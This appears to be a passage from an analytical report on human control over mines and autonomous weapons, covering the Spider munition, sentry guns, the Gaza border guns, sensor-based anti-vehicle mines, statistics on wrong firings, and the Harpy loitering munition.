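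Stockpiles and clearance give more direct evidence. According to Human Rights Watch, 157 of the 162 current members report that they hold no stocks, and 32 have cleared all their known minefields. But clearance is slow. MAG, a British mine-clearance charity, reports in *2026 Clearing the Mines report out now* (2026) that 115,000 anti-personnel mines were destroyed in 2025. If Poland laid all the mines it plans to buy, removing them at that rate would take about 130 years.

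### Are these treaties precedents for human control?

Human Rights Watch's *New Weapons, Proven Precedent* (2020), written with Harvard Law School's human rights clinic, calls control "an underlying principle" of the Mine Ban Treaty, because the treaty bans mines that a victim sets off and permits mines that an operator fires. Docherty made the same argument in her statement to the CCW talks, where she also read the 1907 rule on sea mines too broadly.

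The comparison with command-detonated mines is good evidence for this view. An identical explosive can lie in the same place, and the law treats it differently depending on whether a person decides to fire it. The refusal to exempt timed mines also supports this view, since a short lifespan did not make up for the lack of that decision.

Anti-vehicle mines are the main difficulty with reading the Mine Ban Treaty as a ban on weapons that fire without human control. No human controls when these mines explode, yet the treaty does not ban them. Its stated aim is to end the suffering caused by anti-personnel mines, and it does not require human control over weapons in general.

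The cluster convention fits the argument even less well. It bans ordinary cluster bombs because of their wide effects and their duds, even though a person chooses where and when to drop them. It exempts sensor-fuzed submunitions partly because they can pick out individual vehicles, which they do after the last human act. Human Rights Watch could reply that the gunner still controls a search that lasts seconds and covers a few hectares. That is a reasonable account of why the weapon is tolerable, but none of the five conditions for exemption requires the search to be so short or so small.

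The mine treaty is a better precedent for another prohibition proposed in the same Human Rights Watch report, on weapons that use data such as weight, heat or sound to select people as targets. Anti-personnel mines do this in the crudest way, and 162 states have agreed never to use them. The precedent is still limited, because Russia and the United States never joined the treaty and five states have left it because they felt threatened.

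An army that stays in the treaty can still keep a munition that kills people on foot if a soldier decides to fire it. American engineers built the Spider munition largely around that requirement.

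## Weapons that fire on an operator's order: the Spider munition and border sentry guns

Spider began as a replacement for the long-lived anti-personnel mines that the United States kept for the defence of South Korea. An intruder who disturbs its tripwire sets off an alarm, and a soldier then decides whether to detonate the munition. Remotely operated guns on the borders of South Korea and Israel also leave the decision to fire to a person, but they detect intruders with cameras and other sensors instead of tripwires. How well an operator can protect a farmer on a footpath depends on what the operator can see, how much time there is to decide, and whether the operator's signal gets through.

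### How Spider works

Engineers place the munitions by hand. The Pentagon's test office, the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), followed the weapon for more than a decade. DOT&E's *Spider XM7 Network Command Munition* describes a field of up to 63 control units with six miniature grenade launchers each, so one operator may control 378 grenades. A disturbed tripwire alerts the operator at a control station, which DOT&E says has a range of four kilometres. She can fire one munition, fire several at once or do nothing. She can also use a munition that throws rubber balls. Unlike the footpath mine, the field cannot fire until she acts, even after the engineers have switched it on.

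The operator cannot tell from the tripwire who touched it. In Shephard Media's *US Army tests Spider 1A*, Lieutenant Colonel O'Neal Williams, an Army product manager, stresses that a person "has to actually press the button". According to the same report, soldiers in observation and listening posts help identify the intruder. Unless the operator can see the ground, the decision therefore depends on at least two people and their communication with each other.

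### The override that Congress stopped

The American commander in Korea wanted the option of letting the munition fire without a soldier's order. The US National Research Council's *Alternative Technologies to Replace Antipersonnel Landmines* (2001) describes the proposed "battlefield override switch", a software setting that would let an intruder set off the munition, which would otherwise destroy itself after four hours.

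The Council recorded three reasons for wanting it. A very large attack might present more targets than one operator could handle. Troops withdrawing under fire could leave the field working behind them without an operator. The munitions could also protect anti-tank mines in thinly held areas that nobody was watching. The Joint Chiefs of Staff added a fourth reason, enemy electronic countermeasures, in a 2001 report to Congress quoted in Human Rights Watch's *Back in Business* (2005).

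Human Rights Watch objected that the override turned Spider into an anti-personnel mine as the Mine Ban Treaty defines one. The United States could lawfully build it because it had not joined the treaty, but many of its allies had, and the treaty forbids members to assist with acts it prohibits. The Council called the override "highly contentious" and advised the Pentagon to develop two versions of the software, so that a president who wanted to join the treaty could choose the one without it.

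The Pentagon offered the reassurance that "the operator can regain control of the munitions at any time". But the operator could do so only over a working link, which an enemy with jammers would attack. Jamming would also stop the operator from switching the override on. Unless the munitions changed mode by themselves when they lost contact, a commander who feared jamming would have to switch the override on beforehand, when an operator could still judge each alert. The Council's description includes no such automatic change.

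The Pentagon was due to decide on production in December 2005, but Congress delayed the decision by requiring the Army to first review the possible indiscriminate effects of new mine technologies. Human Rights Watch (2006) attributes this requirement to the override. On 1 August 2006, Senators Patrick Leahy and Arlen Specter introduced a bill to stop the Pentagon from buying victim-activated weapons. The American Prospect (2006) reported that the bill included weapons an operator could also fire, and that many critics considered "man-in-the-loop" a marketing ploy. The critics had a point while the override remained, because a soldier could make a command-detonated weapon victim-activated by changing a setting.

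In its 2006 annual report, DOT&E listed autonomous firing as an ordinary option for Spider's operator. The next year's report added the words "if authorized". In 2008, DOT&E reported that the Army had removed the capability because of "congressional interest and FY08 budget actions". Congress thus brought Spider within the treaty's limits through the budget. By October 2018, according to Landmine Monitor's *United States*, the Pentagon had not funded any victim-activated munition for years.

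### Test results and costs

The Army spent $135 million developing Spider between 1999 and 2004. In 2005 the budget allowed $390 million for 1,620 systems, or about $241,000 each. A year later it allowed $301 million for 907 systems, or about $332,000 each, though the number of munitions bought with each system may have changed.

Removing the override made Spider less capable militarily. In May 2008 the Pentagon's requirements council changed the number of casualties Spider had to be able to cause, to match what it could achieve with operator firing alone. After a trial at Fort Bragg in early 2009, DOT&E concluded that the loss of autonomous firing and the system's complexity together reduced a unit's ability to control the munition field and fight with it. It did not separate the two causes. The Army still sent 66 partial systems, with fewer munitions than usual, to three brigades in Afghanistan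 that year.

Results then improved without the override. In May 2010, soldiers at Fort Leonard Wood set up their fields on time and achieved lethal effects in 15 of 16 missions. DOT&E called Spider effective, provided operators and observers communicated efficiently and had clear rules of engagement. However, 22 of 43 new control units permanently disabled themselves, a safety response meant for tampering, although nobody had tampered with them. Only nine of 30 units could be used the required seven times. A platoon running 20 units for 60 hours might need 86 disposable batteries, costing $2,400.

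After further changes and a third trial in late 2012, DOT&E judged the original Spider effective and practical to use. This suggests that complexity and poor training had caused much of the trouble in 2009. But the Army was by then measuring Spider against the rewritten casualty requirement, so the result doesn't prove that the override had no military value.

An upgraded control station did much worse. DOT&E (2016) reported that it completed 13 of 20 missions (65 per cent) without an essential failure, when the Army required 96 per cent. In an October 2018 trial the figure was 59 per cent, when the requirement was 91 per cent. The system helped the unit respond to only 60 per cent of intrusions, and DOT&E (2019) judged it neither effective nor suitable. The Army planned to fix the software and release the upgrade fully in the summer of 2021.

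DOT&E's summaries of the 2010 and 2018 trials do not report how often operators correctly held fire, or how often they mistook a civilian or friendly soldier for an enemy. The tests therefore give good evidence about whether soldiers can hit intruders with Spider, but almost none about how well they judge when to fire, which is the judgement that distinguishes Spider from a mine.

### South Korea's SGR-A1

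Samsung Techwin developed the SGR-A1 for the South Korean government to guard the demilitarised zone between the two Koreas. *A Robotic Sentry For Korea's Demilitarized Zone* (Kumagai, 2007) describes its built-in machine gun and the low-light camera and pattern-recognition software it uses to distinguish people from animals and objects. According to Military Periscope's *SGR-1 sentry robot*, heat and motion detectors alert a command centre, and the system challenges the intruder by voice and listens for an access code. The system treats everyone who enters the zone as an enemy.

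That assumption is less reckless in a closed military zone than on a village path, but it could still be wrong. A North Korean soldier trying to defect would not know the code, and the law protects him once he has surrendered.

Sources disagree on whether the gun can fire without a person's approval. An essay in Lawfare, a website on national security law, lists the roboticist Ronald Arkin, the BBC, NBC, The Atlantic and the International Review of the Red Cross among those who say it can. Samsung denied this, telling Popular Science in 2007 that a person had to engage a key before pressing the fire button. In 2010 its spokesman Huh Kwang-hak said the robots "cannot automatically fire at detected foreign objects or figures".

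The essay concludes that outsiders cannot be sure whether the gun has an autonomous mode. The passage reproduced in Stanford CIS's *The South Korean Sentry* adds that neither Samsung nor South Korea could admit to such a mode even if one existed. It cites Peter Asaro, a campaigner against such weapons, who points to the bad press South Korea had received about "killer robots". Bad press would be a motive either to issue a false denial or to correct a false report. The number of outlets reporting an autonomous mode is also weak evidence, since several may have relied on the same early descriptions. Kumagai's abstract, for example, states that the robot can fire "if necessary" without explaining who decides when it is necessary.

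Spider's autonomous mode was a software setting that an army could include and leave unused. A similar setting in the sentry gun would not reconcile the accounts, because Huh denied that the gun could fire automatically, not just that soldiers let it. Unless the design changed, either he or the press reports were wrong, and an outside inspection of the software would be the surest way to find out which.

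Huh also argued that human guards lose concentration and fall asleep, according to We Are The Mighty's *These insane robot machine guns guard the Korean DMZ*. That is a good reason to let a machine keep watch, but if Samsung's denial is true, a person still has to approve the shot, and that person may also have lost concentration after a long night of watching uneventful screens.

### The gun towers on the Gaza border

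Israel's barrier around Gaza ran for about 40 miles and cost $1.1 billion. It had a fence, an underground wall, radar, cameras, sensors and remotely controlled machine guns. Haaretz journalist Yaron (2023) reports in *Hamas Drones Targeted IDF* that soldiers operated the guns from a control room to prevent a breach. Duty officers watched the border by video. Public accounts of the Hamas attack leave open whose permission a soldier needed before firing and how clearly the video showed whether someone near the fence was armed.

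Hamas attacked this arrangement at about 6.30 in the morning on 7 October 2023. The Middle East Institute, a Washington research organisation, describes drones dropping explosives on the generators of communications towers and on some of the gun turrets. Snipers fired at the cameras, and Hamas jammed communications from the Israeli army's southern Gaza headquarters. The account of the drone strikes relies partly on Hamas video, which naturally shows its successes. But the Australian Jewish News' *Gaza fence limitations* relays a New York Times report in which four senior Israeli security officials described much the same damage, saying that drones had disabled communications towers, surveillance centres and remotely operated guns.

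The attackers needed little expensive equipment. Stars and Stripes (2023) reported that drones of the kind they used sold online for as little as $6,500. The Independent's *The ‘kamikaze’ weapons Israel’s soldiers will fear most in Gaza* reports that Hamas claimed to have launched 35 single-use attack drones and that the surveillance towers were about two kilometres apart. A 40-mile border would have about 32 towers at that spacing, so the claimed 35 drones would be about one per tower.

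The officials blamed overreliance on the remotely controlled barrier. They also said that border guards had not acted on an urgent intelligence alert that morning, perhaps because they never received or read it. The Christian Science Monitor's *How Israel failed to anticipate Hamas* reports that in 2025 the army and the Shin Bet security service admitted to relying on technology at the expense of people. They were explaining their intelligence failure, which was a wider problem than the guns.

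| Question | Spider without the override | SGR-A1 | Gaza border guns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chose the area? | The commander and the engineers who placed the munitions | The South Korean military, which chose the posts | The Israeli military, which chose the towers |
| Who chose the target profile? | Designers chose what raises the alarm; the operator chooses the target | Engineers: a human figure in the zone; who makes the final choice is disputed | No profile fired the gun; the operator chose the target |
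| How long does it stay live? | It can fire only while an operator, the link and the batteries are working | While it has power and, on Samsung's account, a crew | While it had power, a link and a crew |
| Can anyone recall it? | Yes, by not firing or by collecting the munitions | Yes, on Samsung's account; unclear if it can fire alone | Yes, by not firing |
| What does a human know when it fires? | That something disturbed a wire, and what an observer reports | What the sensors show, on Samsung's account; perhaps nothing if it fires alone | What the video showed |

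### What a remote operator's decision requires

When the link to the weapon breaks, the operator can no longer fire it and usually does not know what is happening. Jamming interfered with soldiers' control of Spider fields in the first operational trial in 2007, and DOT&E was still reporting weaknesses against electronic warfare in 2019. On the Gaza border, the attackers cut off the video feed and the guns within the same few minutes. In that position, an operator's decision to hold fire makes no difference, because the gun cannot fire anyway.

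The operator also needs time between the alert and the last useful moment to fire. The National Research Council noted that nobody knew the reaction time of the proposed system's operators. It suggested placing a separate belt of sensors further out, so that soldiers could react properly "rather than being forced to take almost instantaneous action". If an operator spends 30 seconds asking an observer what he can see, a person running at five metres a second covers 150 metres. Slow equipment also reduces the time available. The Army required the upgraded Spider control unit to run for 30 days, but in a development test it responded too slowly to be effective against intruders after 15 days of continuous use.

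The operator's view has to be good enough to distinguish a civilian from a fighter. This was the main worry about Matrix, a related American system designed to let a soldier with a laptop fire Claymore mines by radio. Steve Goose of Human Rights Watch called "a faraway blip on a laptop screen" an unreliable way to make that distinction (Human Rights Watch, 2005). The Army's programme manager replied that Matrix used infrared and other optical sensors and that soldiers identified targets visually. That answers part of the objection, but the Army did not disclose the operating distance, so outsiders could not judge how much a soldier would see. The Council pointed out that bad weather and rough ground also degrade video. If the farmer on the footpath tripped a Spider wire in fog, the operator would know only that something had tripped it. Unlike a mine, she could still hold fire, but only if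 her orders allowed her to let an unidentified intruder pass.

Operators may decide badly when many alerts arrive at once, even if they could easily handle each one alone. The Council warned that a single operator might struggle to process large amounts of data "under stressful, chaotic conditions", and supporters of the override used the same concern to argue for removing the operator. False alarms add to the load, as the officers who read the sensor printouts for the Ho Chi Minh Trail found. An overloaded operator may start to approve whatever the system presents, a form of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion without checking it. DOT&E's summaries contain no measurement of this, but they record the opposite problem in 2018, when leaders distrusted the upgraded Spider because it was unreliable and complicated. Distrust also weakens control if soldiers learn to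 ignore a system's alarms.

### When the link or the crew fails

The military objection is that an operator-controlled obstacle stops working when the enemy kills the operator or jams her signal, whereas a mine keeps working. This objection is valid but limited. The National Research Council listed both failures among the weaknesses of operator control, and on 7 October an attacker caused several such failures at once.

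Autonomous firing would have solved only part of that problem, because it could not have helped turrets that drones had destroyed. It might have kept working the guns that survived but lost contact with the control room, though public accounts do not give their number. Those guns would have been firing without supervision while Israeli soldiers were moving and fighting near the fence. The override planned for Spider had the same drawback. Commanders would have used it during a withdrawal or a mass attack, when stragglers and fleeing civilians are most likely to cross the ground and nobody is free to look for them.

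A Spider unit that loses its link or disables itself leaves a gap in the defence, which mostly endangers the defending troops, whereas a mine that stays live when it is no longer needed endangers whoever walks there next. An army may reasonably fear the gap more, but the Council thought that even without the override, Spider had significant tactical advantages over the old mines and was less dangerous to civilians and friendly troops.

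The Council did not think operator control was always more humane, because some weapons that complied with the treaty might be less humane than the self-destructing mines the United States already had. It considered keeping those mines the best of the non-compliant options. The United States did keep them, so the Army still had a weapon that could fire after its crew had gone, even without Spider's override.

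A defender can also prepare for the loss of the link by stationing troops close enough to see the obstacle and cover it with their own weapons. Westmoreland made much the same point about McNamara's barrier in Vietnam. But this undercuts one of the main reasons for buying remote weapons, which is to save soldiers. In Gaza, the attackers disabled the remote system within minutes, and the officials who spoke to The New York Times said that Israel had not defended the fence properly.

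## Mines that use sensors and AI to recognise their targets

Spider leaves the decision to fire to a soldier, so it stops working when an enemy cuts the soldier's link to it. Several armies are buying mines that fire by themselves but have better sensors, which should help them avoid hitting the wrong vehicle. Frank Sauer, a researcher at the Bundeswehr University Munich, argues that such a mine can give people more control than an old one, even though nobody approves the shot. His example is a German anti-tank mine from the 1980s.

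### The PARM and Sauer's argument

The Panzerabwehrrichtmine (PARM) stands beside a road and fires a warhead sideways at a passing tank. Its sensor is a thin fibre-optic cable laid across the road. A car can cross the cable safely, but a tank presses on it hard enough to set off the mine. Soldiers can also fire the mine through a command wire (Cociani, 2021, *DSEI 2021*). It deactivates itself after 40 days, according to *Eurosatory 2024* (Valpolini, 2024). Until then, nobody can switch it off remotely.

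Sauer (2024), in *An Ethical Mine Field?*, acknowledges the objection that machines should not make life-and-death decisions, which he has raised himself. But an anti-tank mine already selects and engages its target without a person, and the law permits this. Since a new mine would not take away any human decision at the moment of firing, he compares the old mine's crude sensor with the new mine's better one.

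The new PARM he describes is hypothetical. It keeps the cable and adds a thermal camera, an acoustic sensor and a machine-learning model that checks for the features of the Soviet-designed T-72 tank. The mine fires only if the object is as heavy as a tank and looks, sounds, and gives off heat and exhaust like a T-72. An operator can activate and deactivate it remotely through an encrypted network.

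Sauer breaks meaningful human control into three parts. Foreseeability means the operator can predict what the weapon will do once it is active. Administrability means the operator can take back control at any point, and traceability means someone can be held responsible for the outcome. The old PARM does poorly on foreseeability because a heavy civilian truck with a pebble stuck in its tyre might set it off. The new mine would be harder to set off by mistake, and the operator could switch it off. Sauer concludes that responsibility for its effects would also be easier to trace, and that the law therefore gives a reason to prefer it.

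Sauer's argument is strongest if the hypothetical mine keeps the cable. The mine would fire only when every condition holds, so anything that set it off would also have set off the old PARM in the same place. A bad classifier would let more tanks through, but it could not add wrong firings. That guarantee disappears if designers remove the cable and rely on the other sensors alone. Sauer leaves open whether they should keep the cable.

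The claim about traceability is weaker. The Lieber Institute's *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop*, which concerns drones, argues that responsibility has to rest on a judgement the commander actually makes. Extra sensors add no such judgement, and an off switch adds one only if somebody has the job of deciding whether the mine should still be live. Sauer's standard is also contested, since the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026) blames states' reliance on "meaningful human control" for much of the deadlock in the UN talks.

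Sauer also overstates how strictly the Mine Ban Treaty regulates anti-vehicle mines, on both anti-handling devices and self-deactivation, but neither mistake affects his main comparison.

### Russian mines: the POM-3 and PTKM-1R

Russia's POM-3 anti-personnel mine can recognise its target well but cannot avoid harming civilians. A truck-mounted launcher scatters the mines by rocket at a distance of 5 to 15 km. Each mine has a seismic sensor that detects ground vibrations, which the mine compares with stored patterns of human footsteps. It fires if the match is close enough and the steps are coming nearer. In *Russian POM-3 anti-personnel landmines documented in Ukraine (2022)*, F. and Jenzen-Jones (2022) examined photographs of the mines apparently taken in the Kharkiv region in March 2022. They estimate that a full launcher scatters 600 mines.

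The POM-3 supposedly uses AI to recognise friendly soldiers. F. and Jenzen-Jones note that no independent source has established this, and they find the claim that it can tell soldiers from civilians implausible given what is public about its sensors. *New Russian land mine poses special risk in Ukraine* (2022), a press report, says the sensor can distinguish people from animals, which is more plausible. A mine that could make only that distinction would still kill civilians. Human Rights Watch's *Ukraine* describes the fuze as sensitive and prone to detonate when someone approaches, so a person need not touch the mine to set it off.

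The PTKM-1R is a Russian anti-vehicle mine that soldiers place by hand. Senft explains in *Russian PTKM-1R Top-attack Anti-vehicle Mine Documented in Ukraine (2022)* that the mine compares a vehicle's sound and ground vibration with an internal database. If they match, it launches a submunition, which uses infrared and radar sensors to find the vehicle from above and fires down at its roof. The mine destroys itself after one to ten days.

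Sources disagree about what the PTKM-1R mine will attack. Rosoboronexport's *PTKM-1R*, a sales page from the Russian state arms exporter, claims that the mine picks out armoured vehicles whose noise and vibration meet set parameters. Forces News' *The PTKM-1R* also says it is designed to ignore civilian vehicles. But Fenix Insight's *PTKM-1R*, a munitions database entry, lists soft-skinned vehicles among its possible targets, and an unarmoured army lorry may sound much like a civilian one. Both descriptions could be true if users can change the target profile, but civilians' protection would then depend on the profile users choose.

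The Armourer's Bench's *PTKM-1R* (September 2022) reported that Russia had adopted the mine on a limited basis and had released no footage of it in action. Photographs of the mines on the ground in Ukraine show that Russia deployed them, but not how many vehicles they correctly ignored.

### The American XM204

The XM204 has had more independent scrutiny. Soldiers place it by hand, and once armed it searches for vehicles with radar, seismic and acoustic sensors. It then launches submunitions that have their own sensors. According to *AUSA 2024* (Wasserbly, 2024), the ground sensors are intended to classify threats as vehicles rather than people, and soldiers can set the mine to destroy itself after four hours, 48 hours or 15 days. DOT&E's *Terrain Shaping Obstacles (TSO)* describes the targets more narrowly, as heavy and light tracked vehicles. That profile would exclude cars and buses if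 it works, but bulldozers and some farm machines also run on tracks.

DOT&E assessed the XM204 during trials in 2022. It found that the Army's test strategy was inadequate to show whether the mine would be effective across different terrain and weather, and attributed this to a compressed schedule. The Army had fired too few complete systems at realistic moving targets to estimate well how often the mine hits. Soldiers also placed the mine where it could not track enemy vehicles, because their training had not properly explained how terrain affects the sensors. Commanders who don't know what the sensors can detect cannot predict what the mine will do, even if its software is good.

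The Army went ahead with the XM204 after DOT&E found faults in it in 2022. The manufacturer, Textron Systems (2025), announced that the mine had passed Army-led testing in April 2025, including tests of target engagement. *XM204 terrain-shaping munition achieves Urgent Materiel Release* (Chambers, 2026) reports that the Army first fielded it in Europe on 4 December 2025, with the 2nd Cavalry Regiment in Germany. The Army may have fixed those faults, but Chambers gives no figures for hits or wrong firings. He adds that soldiers can recover the mine if they have not armed it.

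### European mines

TDW, the German company that makes the PARM, is developing a version called PARM NextGen, with first deliveries planned for late 2026. It has vibration, acoustic and infrared sensors instead of the cable. TDW's managing director, Andreas Seitz, told Valpolini that the sensors distinguish better between targets and let the mine determine when to fire. Without the cable, however, the new mine could fire at a vehicle that would not have set off the old one. TDW has also added a remote control with buttons for safe, arm and fire.

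Germany separately ordered 2,600 DM22 mines to replace those it had sent to Ukraine, with an option for 10,000 more. Janes describes the DM22 in one report as an enhanced PARM that can carry an infrared sensor, and in another as the original mine modified so that soldiers can disarm it. Neither report supports describing the order as a purchase of AI mines.

Forcit Defence of Finland makes the Sentry, a networked anti-tank mine that an operator can disarm remotely to let friendly units pass. Cranny-Evans (2024) reports in *Mine warfare looms large as peer warfare returns to the cards* that the mine reacts to a vehicle's presence rather than to the pressure of a wheel or track. Defence Industry Europe's *Forcit Defence delivers Sentry anti-tank mines to Lithuanian Armed Forces* says it identifies "hostile targets" autonomously. Sensors may recognise a type of vehicle, but whether the vehicle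 is hostile depends on who is driving it and what they are doing. Russia and Ukraine both use T-72s, so even Sauer's hypothetical mine could not tell from the type alone whose tank it had detected.

Manufacturers sometimes use "military" just as loosely. The Polish manufacturer Belma says in *Controlled anti-tank anti-vehicle mine* that the mine's fuze detects military vehicles by heat and sound, but lists off-road trucks among the targets. Cranny-Evans found it unclear what the makers of another German mine, the AT2+, meant by its "multi-sensor" capability. Published accounts of these European mines describe sensors and networks but do not establish that any of the mines classifies targets with machine learning, as the mine Sauer describes would.

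| Question | Original PARM | POM-3 | XM204 | Sauer's hypothetical mine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who chose the area? | The commander and the soldiers who placed it | The commander who ordered the rockets fired | The commander and the soldiers who placed it | The commander and the soldiers who placed it |
| Who chose the target profile? | The designers: the pressure of a tank | The designers: approaching human footsteps | The designers: tracked vehicles | The designers, and the data that trained the model: a T-72 |
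| How long does it stay live? | About 40 days | A variable period | 4 hours, 48 hours or 15 days | As long as the operator allows, within any built-in limit |
| Can anyone recall it? | Not from a distance | Not from a distance, so far as published accounts show | Only before arming, so far as published accounts show | Yes, while the link works |
| What does a human know when it fires? | Nothing about the vehicle | Nothing about the person | Nothing about the particular vehicle | What the network reports, if anyone is watching |

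### How many wrong firings to expect

Sauer asks whether a one-in-a-million chance of a false positive would be safe enough, or whether an army should demand one in ten million. The answer depends on how many vehicles pass the mine. In an invented example, 500 civilian vehicles a day drive past a mine for 90 days, making 45,000 passages, and soldiers replace the mine each time it fires. If the chance of a wrong firing on each passage is *p*, the expected number of wrong firings is 45,000 × *p*, and the chance of at least one is 1 − (1 − *p*)^45,000.

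| Chance of a wrong firing per passage | Expected wrong firings | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 4.5 | 99% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.045 | 4% |
| 1 in 10,000,000 | 0.0045 | 0.4% |

A mine that is right 99.99 per cent of the time would therefore almost certainly hit a civilian vehicle on this road. Even an error rate of one in a million becomes worrying when there are many mines. If every vehicle passes ten such mines, the expected number of wrong firings rises to 0.45, and the chance of at least one rises to 36 per cent. Time limits reduce the risk because fewer vehicles pass each mine. Only 7,500 civilian vehicles would pass a single mine in 15 days, the longest XM204 setting.

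An army would also struggle to prove such a low error rate. To be 95 per cent confident that a mine fires wrongly no more than once in a million passages, testers would need about three million representative passages without a mistake.

The last column of the table assumes that errors are independent, so one vehicle's safe passage is no evidence that the next will pass safely. That assumption fails for identical mines because they share the same software and blind spots. If the model mistakes one kind of tracked excavator for a tank, every mine with that model is likely to make the same mistake nearly every time. The excavator might be so rare in the test traffic that the measured error rate is still one in a million. But if a builder drove one past a mine every day, and soldiers replaced the mine each time it fired, there could be up to 90 wrongful firings in 90 days.

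Several sensors in one mine can share errors too. If two checks each wrongly accept one civilian vehicle in 1,000, and their errors are independent, both will wrongly accept only one in a million. If both checks fail on the same vehicles, the combined rate stays at one in 1,000. Sauer's four tests probably share some errors, since an excavator is heavy, hot and loud and runs on tracks.

Shared errors also tend to come in clusters. On 1,000 roads like the one in the example, with an error rate of one in a million, the expected total is 45 wrong firings every 90 days. If the errors were independent, the actual total would usually be fairly close to 45, but with a shared fault there might be none for years and then hundreds in a few days, perhaps after a software update or the first snow. A network would help because an operator who heard about the first mistake could switch off the other mines,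 although on a remote road she might not hear about it for days.

### Deception and tanks that should be spared

An enemy may also cause errors on purpose. Sauer acknowledges that false sensor readings can fool machine-learning systems, and that someone might trick a mine relying only on computer vision into firing at a minivan. Keeping the cable would guard against this, because a minivan does not press on it as a tank does. The cable cannot prevent the model from failing to recognise a real tank, an error that mainly endangers the defenders and may lead them to demand a looser profile.

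Correctly recognising a tank doesn't always make it right to fire. Sauer relies on the legal idea that some objects are military by nature, and a tank is among the clearest examples. But its crew may be trying to surrender, or it may be carrying wounded civilians out of a village. An armoured ambulance may have the same chassis and engine as a troop carrier. A bus may also be so close to a lawful target that the explosion would kill its passengers, and a classifier that detects only tanks would not account for the bus.

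Sauer could fairly reply that the old PARM cannot detect any of this either, and that his mine has an off switch. But the switch helps only if an operator is watching the road or hears about the evacuation in time. An army that cites the switch as a safeguard therefore has to assign someone to do this, which reduces the manpower savings that make mines attractive.

The reply fails altogether for mines aimed at people. A profile based on a tank's weight, shape and sound excludes nearly all civilians, but no comparable physical signature distinguishes a fighter from a civilian. Even a camera that could detect a rifle could not reliably distinguish a soldier from a hunter, or detect whether the soldier was trying to surrender. Sauer limits his case to anti-vehicle mines and considers victim-activated anti-personnel mines incompatible with the law. The ICRC wants a ban on all autonomous weapons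 that target people.

### Would better mines mean more mines?

Commanders may lay a mine more often, nearer to homes or for longer if they consider it safer. If an army cuts the error rate to a tenth but exposes ten times as much civilian traffic to its mines, the expected number of wrong firings stays the same. Networking could also lengthen exposure because, as Senft notes, armies could leave a monitored mine in place much longer than one that must destroy itself. He describes an American call for proposals for a mine that could wait on standby for up to six months and then stay in a "pre-armed mode" for 30 days. The standby time is harmless if the mine cannot fire during it, but it makes the arming order and the radio link more important.

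Recent orders are large. Polygon Journal's *Czech Republic to reinforce anti-tank capabilities with 10,000 Finnish Sentry mines* dates the Czech framework agreement to 5 December 2024 and values it at up to 4.08 billion koruna, or about $172 million. Lithuania, which has also received Sentry mines, expects to need about €600 million over ten years for obstacles and other measures to slow an invasion. Sauer attributes the return of such mines in Europe to Russia's invasion of Ukraine and the success of Russian minefields against Ukraine's 2023 counter-offensive. The figures do not show that better sensors caused the demand, because frightened governments might have bought older mines if no new ones had been on sale.

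Better mines could also reduce the number needed for a given task. Forcit, which manufactures the Sentry mine, told Cranny-Evans that nine of them can close a two-lane road that would take about 26 pressure mines. But an army might use the saving to mine three roads instead of one. Price may also limit how many mines are used. An earlier American mine with target sensors, the M93 Hornet, cost $119,190 each in 1996, and only 441 were made before the programme ended. An army that wanted to prevent growth in mine use could cap the number of live mines and the days they stay armed, instead of relying on their accuracy or cost.

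### What a mine should do when its link is cut

Sauer asks whether a networked mine should disable itself when it loses contact with its operator, since the operator then has less control, but he does not answer the question. Shutting down protects civilians and friendly troops, but it also lets an enemy open a path through the minefield with a jammer, the same weakness Spider has.

The Sentry's makers chose the opposite. CZ DEFENCE's *STV GROUP will supply the Czech Army with the most modern anti-tank* reports that the mine can keep operating autonomously when electronic warfare disrupts communications. The field then remains an obstacle, but the operator can no longer disarm it for a retreating unit or a column of refugees. An anti-handling mechanism also detonates the mine if someone tampers with it. If the radio fails permanently while the fuze still works, clearance teams can neither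 switch the mine off nor safely lift it.

A compromise is to permit the mine to fire only for a short period, which the operator must keep renewing. In the earlier traffic example, about 125 more civilian vehicles would pass a mine that shut down six hours after losing contact, compared with 15,000 for one that ran for another 30 days. At one wrong firing in 10,000 passages, the expected number of wrong firings falls from 1.5 to 0.0125. A commander expecting an armoured attack on an evacuated road could reasonably allow days instead of hours, as long as someone had checked that the road was empty and the mine still shut down when the period ended.

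Renewing permission requires radio signals, which an enemy can detect. TDW's remote control for PARM NextGen transmits only briefly between long silences, partly to avoid detection and jamming. The mine therefore cannot use silence to detect that its operator has gone. The control works over "several hundred meters", so troops who arm the mines and drive away may lose the link within a minute or two, even without jamming. Seitz says the mine makes itself completely safe at its 30-day time limit. Valpolini does not say whether an armed mine would do anything sooner if its operator drove out of range.

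## Drones that wait for targets: anti-radar munitions and the war in Ukraine

The Harpy is an Israeli loitering munition, a drone with a warhead. It circles over enemy territory, searches for radar signals and dives on the radar that sends them. Its maker, Israel Aerospace Industries, advertises it as fully autonomous and says users can launch it without knowing where the target is. Like the CAPTOR mine at sea, the Harpy waits for a signal and attacks without anyone's approval.

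The Harpy's users choose where it waits. Jensen (2020), in *Autonomy and Precautions in the Law of Armed Conflict*, cites a description of the current model, the Harpy NG, as able to fly for up to nine hours over an area that its users designate. The Harpy fits the definition of an autonomous weapon in the ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2016), which covers any weapon that can select and attack targets without human intervention. Many other loitering munitions fit it less neatly because, as the academic report *Loitering Munitions Unpredictability* points out, a person rather than a sensor reading releases the force.

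### How the Harpy denies the use of radar

An air-defence crew needs its radar to find aircraft, but if the crew switches it on while a Harpy is overhead, the Harpy follows the signal to the radar. If the radar stays off, enemy aircraft can fly past unseen. Palladyne AI's *HARPY Anti-Radiation Loitering Munition*, a vendor's product page, describes the result as a "safe corridor" inside enemy airspace.

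That is a sales claim, and independent evidence would be hard to collect even after a war. A count of destroyed radars would leave out every crew that kept its radar off out of fear, just as GAO could not count the Iraqi drivers who avoided a minefield. The effect also ends when the last Harpy comes down. Each can fly for nine hours, so an attacker would need at least three in succession to cover an area for a day, while a single load of scatterable mines can last 15 days.

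### Why a radar signal is a narrower profile than a human shape

Engineers can record the frequency and pulse pattern of an air-defence radar and program the weapon to search for a match. Few civilians have any reason to own such a radar, so a match is better evidence of a military target than a human shape, which soldiers and civilians share.

Suppose an area contains four air-defence radars and one civilian radar with a similar signal, and a weapon attacks whichever it detects first. If each is equally likely to be detected first, the chance of hitting the civilian radar is 20 per cent. If the same area contains 20 soldiers and 980 residents, a weapon that attacks the first human shape it detects has a 98 per cent chance of hitting a civilian. The commander can also reduce the first risk by locating the civilian radar beforehand and excluding it, but she cannot do this for 980 people who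 come and go.

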